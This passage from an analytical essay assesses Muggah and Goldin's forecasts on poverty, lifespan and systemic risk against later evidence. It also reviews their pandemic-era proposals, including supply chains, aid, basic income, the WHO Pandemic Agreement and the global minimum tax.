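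Muggah used the best number available when he wrote, but later estimates were lower. In June 2021 the World Bank cut the total to 97 million in a second post with the same title. Its *Global Progress in Reducing Extreme Poverty Grinds to a Halt* (2022) put the increase in 2020 at about 70 million, still the largest in one year since monitoring began in 1990. The 70 million is a year-on-year rise, so the fair comparison is with the earlier figure of 88 million, which was about a quarter too high.

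The poverty line has also risen, from $1.90 a day when Muggah wrote to $2.15 in 2022 and $3.00 in June 2025, according to ONE's *Poverty's meteoric rise* (2025). Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains that the last change added 125 million people to the official count without making anyone poorer. This increase matches Muggah's number only by coincidence.

The aftermath of the pandemic matters more than the size of the first shock. The number of people living on less than $3 a day fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty*, but the rate is no lower than in 2019. If poverty had kept falling at its 2000 to 2013 pace, 243 million fewer people would be poor today. Mahler (2026) calculates in *Extreme Poverty* that the global rate will rise from about 10 per cent to about 15 per cent by 2050 if countries stay on their current paths.

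Part of the reason is that populations are growing by nearly 2.5 per cent a year in countries where extreme poverty is common and by 0.5 per cent elsewhere. Suppose two countries each have 100 people, and half the people in one and none in the other live in extreme poverty, so the overall rate is 25 per cent. After 25 years at those growth rates, the countries have about 185 and 113 people. Even if the poor country has cut its own rate to 45 per cent, the overall rate has risen to 28 per cent.

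### Living to 100, or 150

Muggah's boldest forecasts concern lifespan. In 2020 he wrote in Thrive Global that "depending on where they live, most people born in 2000" could expect to reach 100, and that gene editing and regenerative medicine could raise average life expectancy to 150 by the end of the century. The second claim is a hope rather than a projection. The first resembles a projection in a 2009 Lancet paper by Christensen and colleagues, which was for long-lived rich countries and held only if past progress continued.

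Testing either requires distinguishing between two kinds of life expectancy. Period life expectancy, the figure in most news reports, is how long a baby would live on average if this year's death rates never changed. Cohort life expectancy is how long people born in a given year actually live on average, including the effect of any later improvements in medicine, so for people born in 2000 it has to be a forecast.

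*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) used six methods to forecast life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries. For people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each year of birth. Had that continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. All six methods forecast slower gains for those born from 1939 to 2000, between 0.22 and 0.29 years per year of birth, with no group reaching an average of 100.

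More than half of the slowdown comes from death rates among children under five. Among 100 people born together, saving one baby who then lives to 80 raises the average lifespan by 0.8 years, while saving one 85-year-old who lives six more years raises it by 0.06. Rich countries have few infant deaths left to prevent, so they have already made their largest gains. Andrade and colleagues tested whether their methods were biased toward low forecasts by "forecasting" the lifespans of people born from 1919 to 1938, which were already known. Some methods produced forecasts that were too low, but generally not by enough to explain the slowdown. In Switzerland, even doubling the forecast rate of improvement left gains well below the earlier pace.

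This does not quite refute Muggah, because early deaths pull an average down, so more than half of a group can reach 100 even if its average lifespan is below 100. The study's rates imply an average in the mid to high nineties for women born in 2000 in the leading country, so the claim could come true for them on the most favourable forecast. A much less favourable 2024 study by Olshansky and colleagues estimated that no more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men will reach 100 unless medicine can slow ageing itself, according to the German journal sportärztezeitung. For the world, where period life expectancy is about 73, the claim about "most people born in 2000" is far too optimistic.

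Life expectancy shows no sign yet of a fixed ceiling, however. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, followed 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. Gains slowed sharply in the regions with the shortest lives, but where life expectancy was highest, it kept rising by about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women.

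To reach an average life expectancy of 150, even Japan, at about 85, would have to add some 65 years between 2020 and 2100, or almost ten months every year. The best long-run record is three months a year over 160 years, for women in whichever country had the highest life expectancy at the time.

Maximum age, unlike average life expectancy, depends on a single person. Jeanne Calment of France died in 1997 at 122. Muggah wrote that her record would not last, but nobody has matched it so far. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) explains that in the long-lived countries Olshansky and colleagues studied, average life expectancy rose between 1990 and 2019 while maximum lifespan did not change. The record could still fall without any breakthrough, because a larger number of centenarians would mean more people with a chance of beating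 it.

### Trends that run out

The urban forecast is the most reliable of the four. The urban share of the population changes by a fraction of a percentage point a year, censuses record it, and most of the adults of 2050 are already alive. The forecast of further warming over the next decade or two is nearly as reliable, because emissions change slowly and much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Temperatures in 2100 are much less certain, since they depend on what governments and energy companies do.

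In 2020, poverty and lifespan also looked like steady trends with decades of good data behind them. Both have slowed because most of the countries that had cut poverty fastest had few extremely poor people left, and rich countries had few infant deaths left to prevent. Poverty will now keep falling at the earlier pace only if there is peace and growth in countries such as Nigeria and Sudan, and both depend heavily on politics. Muggah credited progress to political leadership, incentives and regulation, none of which can be extrapolated to 2050. Extending the lifespan trend requires a treatment that slows ageing, and the forecast of a 150-year lifespan depends on it entirely.

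## Systemic risk, pandemics and the authors' proposals

Trend lines leave out sudden crises, such as a banking collapse or an epidemic, that begin in one place and interrupt progress almost everywhere. Goldin had studied such crises for years before he wrote *Terra Incognita* with Muggah, and many of their proposals follow from that work.

### The butterfly defect

Goldin calls the systemic risks of unmanaged globalisation the "butterfly defect", a phrase that came out of a conversation with a student working as his research assistant. It plays on the butterfly effect, the idea that a tiny disturbance can have huge consequences far away. *The Butterfly Defect* (Goldin and Mariathasan, 2014) applied the phrase to finance, supply chains, pandemics, infrastructure and the environment. In an LSE blog post that year, Goldin explained that a systemic risk lies in the structure of a system and not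 in any one part of it.

Verkhivker (2015), in *Book Review*, retells one of the book's examples, the blackout of August 2003. A bug in an Ohio alarm system kept staff from noticing that power lines were overloaded. Lines then failed across the American Northeast, the failures spread to New York's grid, and the blackout caused between $6 billion and $10 billion in damage.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

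1. Connection creates dependence. A firm that can buy parts abroad stops making them.
2. Dependence spreads shocks. When the supplier closes, the firm has to stop work too.
3. No state can contain such shocks alone, because many of them start outside its borders.
4. The world therefore needs stronger international institutions.

The financial crisis of 2008 is the main evidence. Goldin and Mariathasan (2014), in *To preserve the benefits from globalization global connectivity requires global coordination*, point out that finance already had well-funded regulators and vast amounts of data, and that these neither averted the crisis nor contained it quickly. Other global networks had weaker oversight. A sceptic could ask why more institutions would help if the best ones failed, but the later record supports Goldin. After 2008, regulators agreed internationally to make banks hold more capital,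 and the big banks got through 2020 without a collapse, although governments and central banks were also supporting the whole economy.

Goldin and Mariathasan offered six principles, which include avoiding reliance on a single supplier or place, setting resources aside for emergencies and holding firms everywhere to the same legal standards. Verkhivker, who otherwise admired the book, found the principles too general and wanted specific remedies for particular networks. The complaint is fair, because the right remedy depends a great deal on the network.

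### Ten banks

In *How to survive and thrive in our age of uncertainty*, Muggah and Goldin wrote that even the smallest local glitches can have "planetary ramifications". But links between firms often absorb small glitches better than large ones.

In a hypothetical group of ten banks that share all losses equally, each bank can absorb a loss of 2 before it fails. If one bank loses 10, each bears 1 and none fails, whereas that bank would have failed on its own. If it loses 30, each bears 3 and all ten fail. If the banks shared losses only in pairs, two of them would bear 15 each and fail, and the other eight would lose nothing.

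Pairs do worse than full sharing when the loss is 10, however, because two banks then bear 5 each and both fail. The better arrangement depends on how common large losses are. If a fraction p of losses are 30 and the rest are 10, full sharing causes an average of 10p failures per loss, while pairs always cause two. Full sharing is better than pairs if fewer than one loss in five is large. It is better than having no links, where each loss causes one bank to fail, only if fewer than one in ten is large.

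Economists have found the same pattern in more realistic models. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, modelled banks that borrow from one another but must pay depositors, workers and other outsiders first. When shocks are small, the safest network is one in which each bank spreads its interbank debts evenly across all the others, and the most fragile is a ring in which each bank owes all of them to one neighbour. Once a shock exceeds the banks' spare cash, dense links spread the damage, and networks divided into loosely connected groups do better.

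Loose links leave more of the loss with depositors and other outsiders. In the example, two paired banks absorb 4 of the 30 lost, so outsiders lose 26, whereas ten banks absorb 20 before they fail, so outsiders lose 10.

Cabrales, Gottardi and Vega-Redondo (2017), in *Risk-sharing and contagion in networks*, considered the whole range of possible shocks and found that full integration is best when very large shocks are rare, while the smallest possible groups are best when such shocks are common. They assumed that ten failures are ten times as bad as one. If ten at once are much worse than that, as 2008 suggests, large shocks should be given more weight. They also found that when groups of intermediate size are best, banks left to choose their own partners form some groups that are too large and one that is too small. This finding supports Goldin's case for coordination better than the claim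 alone that dependence spreads shocks, because it gives a reason why separate decisions go wrong.

Goldin said that financial crises, pandemics and supply-chain failures have "the same underlying causes and solutions". The research gives less support to this claim. Acemoglu and colleagues note that in some models of production, the risk of a large downturn depends on whether a few firms or sectors are far more connected than the rest, not on the number of links. *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (2026) models firms that cannot replace a missing input with another. The size of their precautionary stocks helps determine whether the network is resilient or fragile.

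A virus differs even more from a financial loss. When ten banks share a loss, each bears a tenth of it, but a virus passed to ten people is no weaker in any of them. Links between countries therefore give no protection against infection itself, but they help countries share vaccines, data and medical knowledge.

### The pandemic as a test

COVID-19 is Goldin and Muggah's main case. In a BBC series two years earlier, Goldin had called a pandemic "the most likely cause of the next financial crisis", according to STIAS's *Urgent need for more social cohesion and better-regulated globalisation* (2020). In March 2020 Goldin and Muggah described the outbreak as "a crisis foretold". They cited more than 12,000 recorded outbreaks since 1980 and blamed governments for giving international institutions too little money and authority. They wrote that the fault at the World Health Organization (WHO)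 lay with its "shareholders, not its personnel".

The warning was right, though it did not predict when the pandemic would come. The complaint about money was also sound, because most of the WHO's budget came from voluntary contributions, many of them tied to projects the donors chose. In 2022 its members agreed to raise their compulsory contributions in stages to half of the core budget. The United States, its largest donor, left in January 2026, and the WHO cut its two-year budget by about a fifth.

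Goldin and Muggah also reported an estimate by Harvard researchers that 20 to 60 per cent of the world's people could catch the virus and 14 to 42 million might die. With a world population of 7.8 billion, both ends of the range imply that about 0.9 per cent of infected people would die. The WHO later estimated 14.9 million excess deaths (deaths above the number normally expected) for 2020 and 2021. The Economist's modelled estimate was around 27 million by late 2023, when governments had reported only about 7 million deaths from the disease.

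The estimate was therefore good, but partly by luck. Far more than 60 per cent of people eventually caught the virus, but a smaller share of them died than the researchers had assumed, largely because vaccines and earlier infections had given many people some protection.

A forecast about hunger did much worse. Muggah and Goldin (2020) wrote in *COVID-19 is increasing multiple kinds of inequality* that "many more people" would die of starvation and poverty than of the disease, and Goldin repeated the claim about starvation in 2021. Extra deaths on that scale would probably have shown up early among small children, but United Nations estimates of child deaths kept falling in 2020 and 2021.

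### Supply chains, reserves and walls

In March 2020 Goldin and Muggah expected that the splitting of production among many countries would turn out to have peaked in 2019. They thought the pandemic would speed up the return of factories to places near their customers. The volume of world trade in goods fell by about 5 per cent in 2020 but passed its 2019 level the next year. The value of trade in goods and services rose from about $25 trillion in 2019 to about $33 trillion in 2024, partly because of inflation.

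Trade can grow without production becoming more fragmented, so these totals are not fully conclusive. But companies that moved final assembly from China to Vietnam or Mexico often kept buying Chinese parts, which adds a border crossing. There is little sign of the general retreat that Goldin and Muggah expected. By June 2021 Goldin had changed his emphasis. In *The World After the Coronavirus*, he cited record container prices and busy American ports as evidence that talk of deglobalisation did not match the facts.

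He also called resilience a "false rubric" for bringing production home, since supermarkets had stocked fruit from all over the world even at the height of the lockdowns. The 2022 shortage of baby formula in the United States supports his argument. The country made nearly all its formula at home, but a few companies dominated production. The closure of one factory in Michigan emptied shelves across the country, and the government flew in supplies from Europe.

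Fruit is a poor guide to trade in an emergency, however. Governments do not usually ban fruit exports in a pandemic, but dozens restricted exports of masks and other medical goods in 2020, and India held back vaccine exports in 2021 when its own cases soared. A country cannot rely on having many foreign suppliers when everyone else needs the same product at the same time. National reserves protect it better in that case, and Goldin's own principle of setting resources aside allows for them. Making everything at home costs much more and leaves a country exposed to failures in its own factories.

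Goldin and Muggah argue against closing borders. They say that there is "no wall high enough" to keep out the next pandemic, and that high walls do keep out the technology, people and will to cooperate that countries need against it. The first claim is too strong. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020, and over the next two years it had fewer deaths than expected in normal times. Taiwan, which Goldin and Muggah praised as an example to follow, also shut out most foreign visitors.

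The second half of their reply is more convincing. Closing the border delayed the virus's spread in New Zealand, and the country could later reopen with few deaths because most of its people had received a vaccine that scientists in Germany and the United States had developed. New Zealand is also a remote island country, and few others could have done the same.

### Money for poor countries and poor people

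In March 2020, Goldin and Muggah called for a "global Marshall plan", named after the American programme that helped rebuild Western Europe from 1948. Rich governments and international lenders would pay for it. In October they cited an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that developing countries needed $2.5 trillion, of which they had received less than $100 billion. Goldin later compared the same $100 billion with the $17 trillion that rich countries had found for themselves.

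Nothing on the scale of a Marshall plan followed. The largest single step came in August 2021, when the IMF created $650 billion of reserve assets. It distributed them according to each country's share in the fund, which broadly follows the size of its economy, so low-income countries got only about $21 billion.

Goldin wanted creditors to write off poor countries' debts. The Group of 20 large economies (G20) instead let 48 countries postpone about $13 billion in payments, and then set up a slow procedure for reducing debts case by case. Zambia applied in early 2021 and did not reach a deal with its government creditors until 2023.

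Aid from rich governments rose slightly in 2020 to a record $161 billion, despite British cuts, although Goldin wrote in 2021 that it had fallen. It did fall in 2024, and much more steeply in 2025, when the United States dismantled its aid agency.

The proposal for a basic income during the crisis came closer to being adopted. Goldin and Muggah reasoned that ordinary stimulus would do little while factories were shut and customers had to stay at home, so governments should make sure everyone could eat. In *Viral Inequality*, published by Project Syndicate, they also recommended universal minimum incomes as a longer-term remedy, with more progressive taxes and better tax collection to pay for such measures.

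Governments sent emergency cash to well over a billion people. Brazil paid about 67 million people, nearly a third of its population, and poverty there fell temporarily in 2020. Most programmes ended within months, and no large country turned its payments into a permanent universal income.

Paying for these proposals was harder than Goldin and Muggah expected. They relied on record low interest rates, and in 2021 Goldin wrote that there were "no critical debt thresholds", provided governments invested what they borrowed in growth. Central banks raised rates sharply from 2022, and Sri Lanka and Ghana defaulted that year. Rich countries have so far not defaulted on their larger debts, but the advice was risky for poorer ones.

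### The Pandemic Agreement

Goldin and Muggah's most specific institutional proposal was a "robust multilateral mechanism" to prevent another pandemic. They thought a coalition of willing countries, led by the European Union and China, should act without waiting for everyone else and drag the United States along.

Something similar began a year later, in March 2021, when leaders from all regions backed a binding pandemic treaty, "with the European Council at the forefront", according to The Independent Panel's *IGWG 6 Statement* (2026). The WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It does not yet bind any country, because countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens (WHO, 2026).

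Under the annex, a country that detected a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, it would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies developed from them. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would set aside 20 per cent of their output for the WHO to distribute, at least half of it free.

Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. After another round in November, they committed to finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

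The main obstacle is distrust. In *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, Cullinan (2026) reports that African countries want access and benefits on an equal footing. They propose that countries or regions keep their own samples and data, and that a manufacturer get access only after accepting their terms and signing a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. Others argue that companies can often find genetic sequences elsewhere. Pakistan replied that finding them elsewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share faster "when they can see what comes back".

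Their caution is reasonable, because a country that reports a virus can be penalised within days, while any benefit comes months later. When South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many governments banned travellers from southern Africa, where vaccines were still scarce.

In September 2026, delegates were also still negotiating how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases would take part, according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*.

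Distrust has limited what the agreement can do. Its text denies the WHO any power to change national laws or order lockdowns, so even a completed treaty would give states a duty to cooperate without transferring much authority. The same states have gone further with a less publicised reform, the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, which are the existing rules on reporting outbreaks. The amendments came into force for most countries in September 2025. The Independent Panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) credits them with better detection of health threats and better access to finance and medical supplies.

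For some other risks, Goldin's answer to distrust is to gather the smallest group that can make the biggest difference. A dozen or so countries produce about 80 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, so they could achieve a lot without the rest. His example for antibiotic resistance is less convincing. He wrote that New York State uses more antibiotics than all of sub-Saharan Africa, but the region has more than 50 times as many people, and New Yorkers cannot plausibly take 50 times as many antibiotics each.

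Goldin accepts that small groups of countries are not enough to deal with pandemics, because a new virus can appear anywhere. Willing countries can write the rules and pay for vaccines, but the country where the next outbreak starts still has to report it.

### Health care, internet access and tax

In Thrive Global, Muggah called universal health coverage the most obvious way to narrow gaps in health. He and his colleagues wanted governments to mandate universal broadband, retrain workers and strengthen social protection. They also wanted governments to reach global or regional agreements on data, privacy, competition and tax.

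| Proposal | Who would act | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal health coverage | National governments | The WHO's index of coverage stood at 71 out of 100 in 2023; about 4.6 billion people lacked some essential services |
| Universal broadband | Governments and telecoms firms | About three quarters of people were online in 2025, up from about 60% in 2020 |
| Retraining | Governments and employers | Many national schemes, but no common target to check them against |
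| Data and privacy | Groups of states | No global agreement; in 2023 the United States dropped its support for trade rules on free data flows |
| Competition | Groups of states | No global agreement; the European Union has its own rules for the largest platforms |
| Company tax | Groups of states | A 15% minimum in many countries, with a wide exemption for American groups |

Cheaper phones and networks drove much of the growth in internet use, which would probably have continued without any mandate. Tax is a better test of the proposals because it required governments to cooperate. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 per cent tax wherever they operate. If a company paid only 5 per cent in one country, another could collect the remaining 10, which removes much of the reason to move profits to a tax haven.

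Goldin welcomed the principle but thought the rate too low and the number of companies too small. The European Union, Britain and Japan began to apply the tax in 2024. The United States objected to other countries topping up its companies' taxes, and in January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt American groups from the main rules. The sociologist Edward Webster, reviewing a later book by Goldin, had complained that Goldin pays too little attention to power, particularly concentrated economic power. The exemption is a good example, since the country with the most large multinationals was also best able to refuse the tax.
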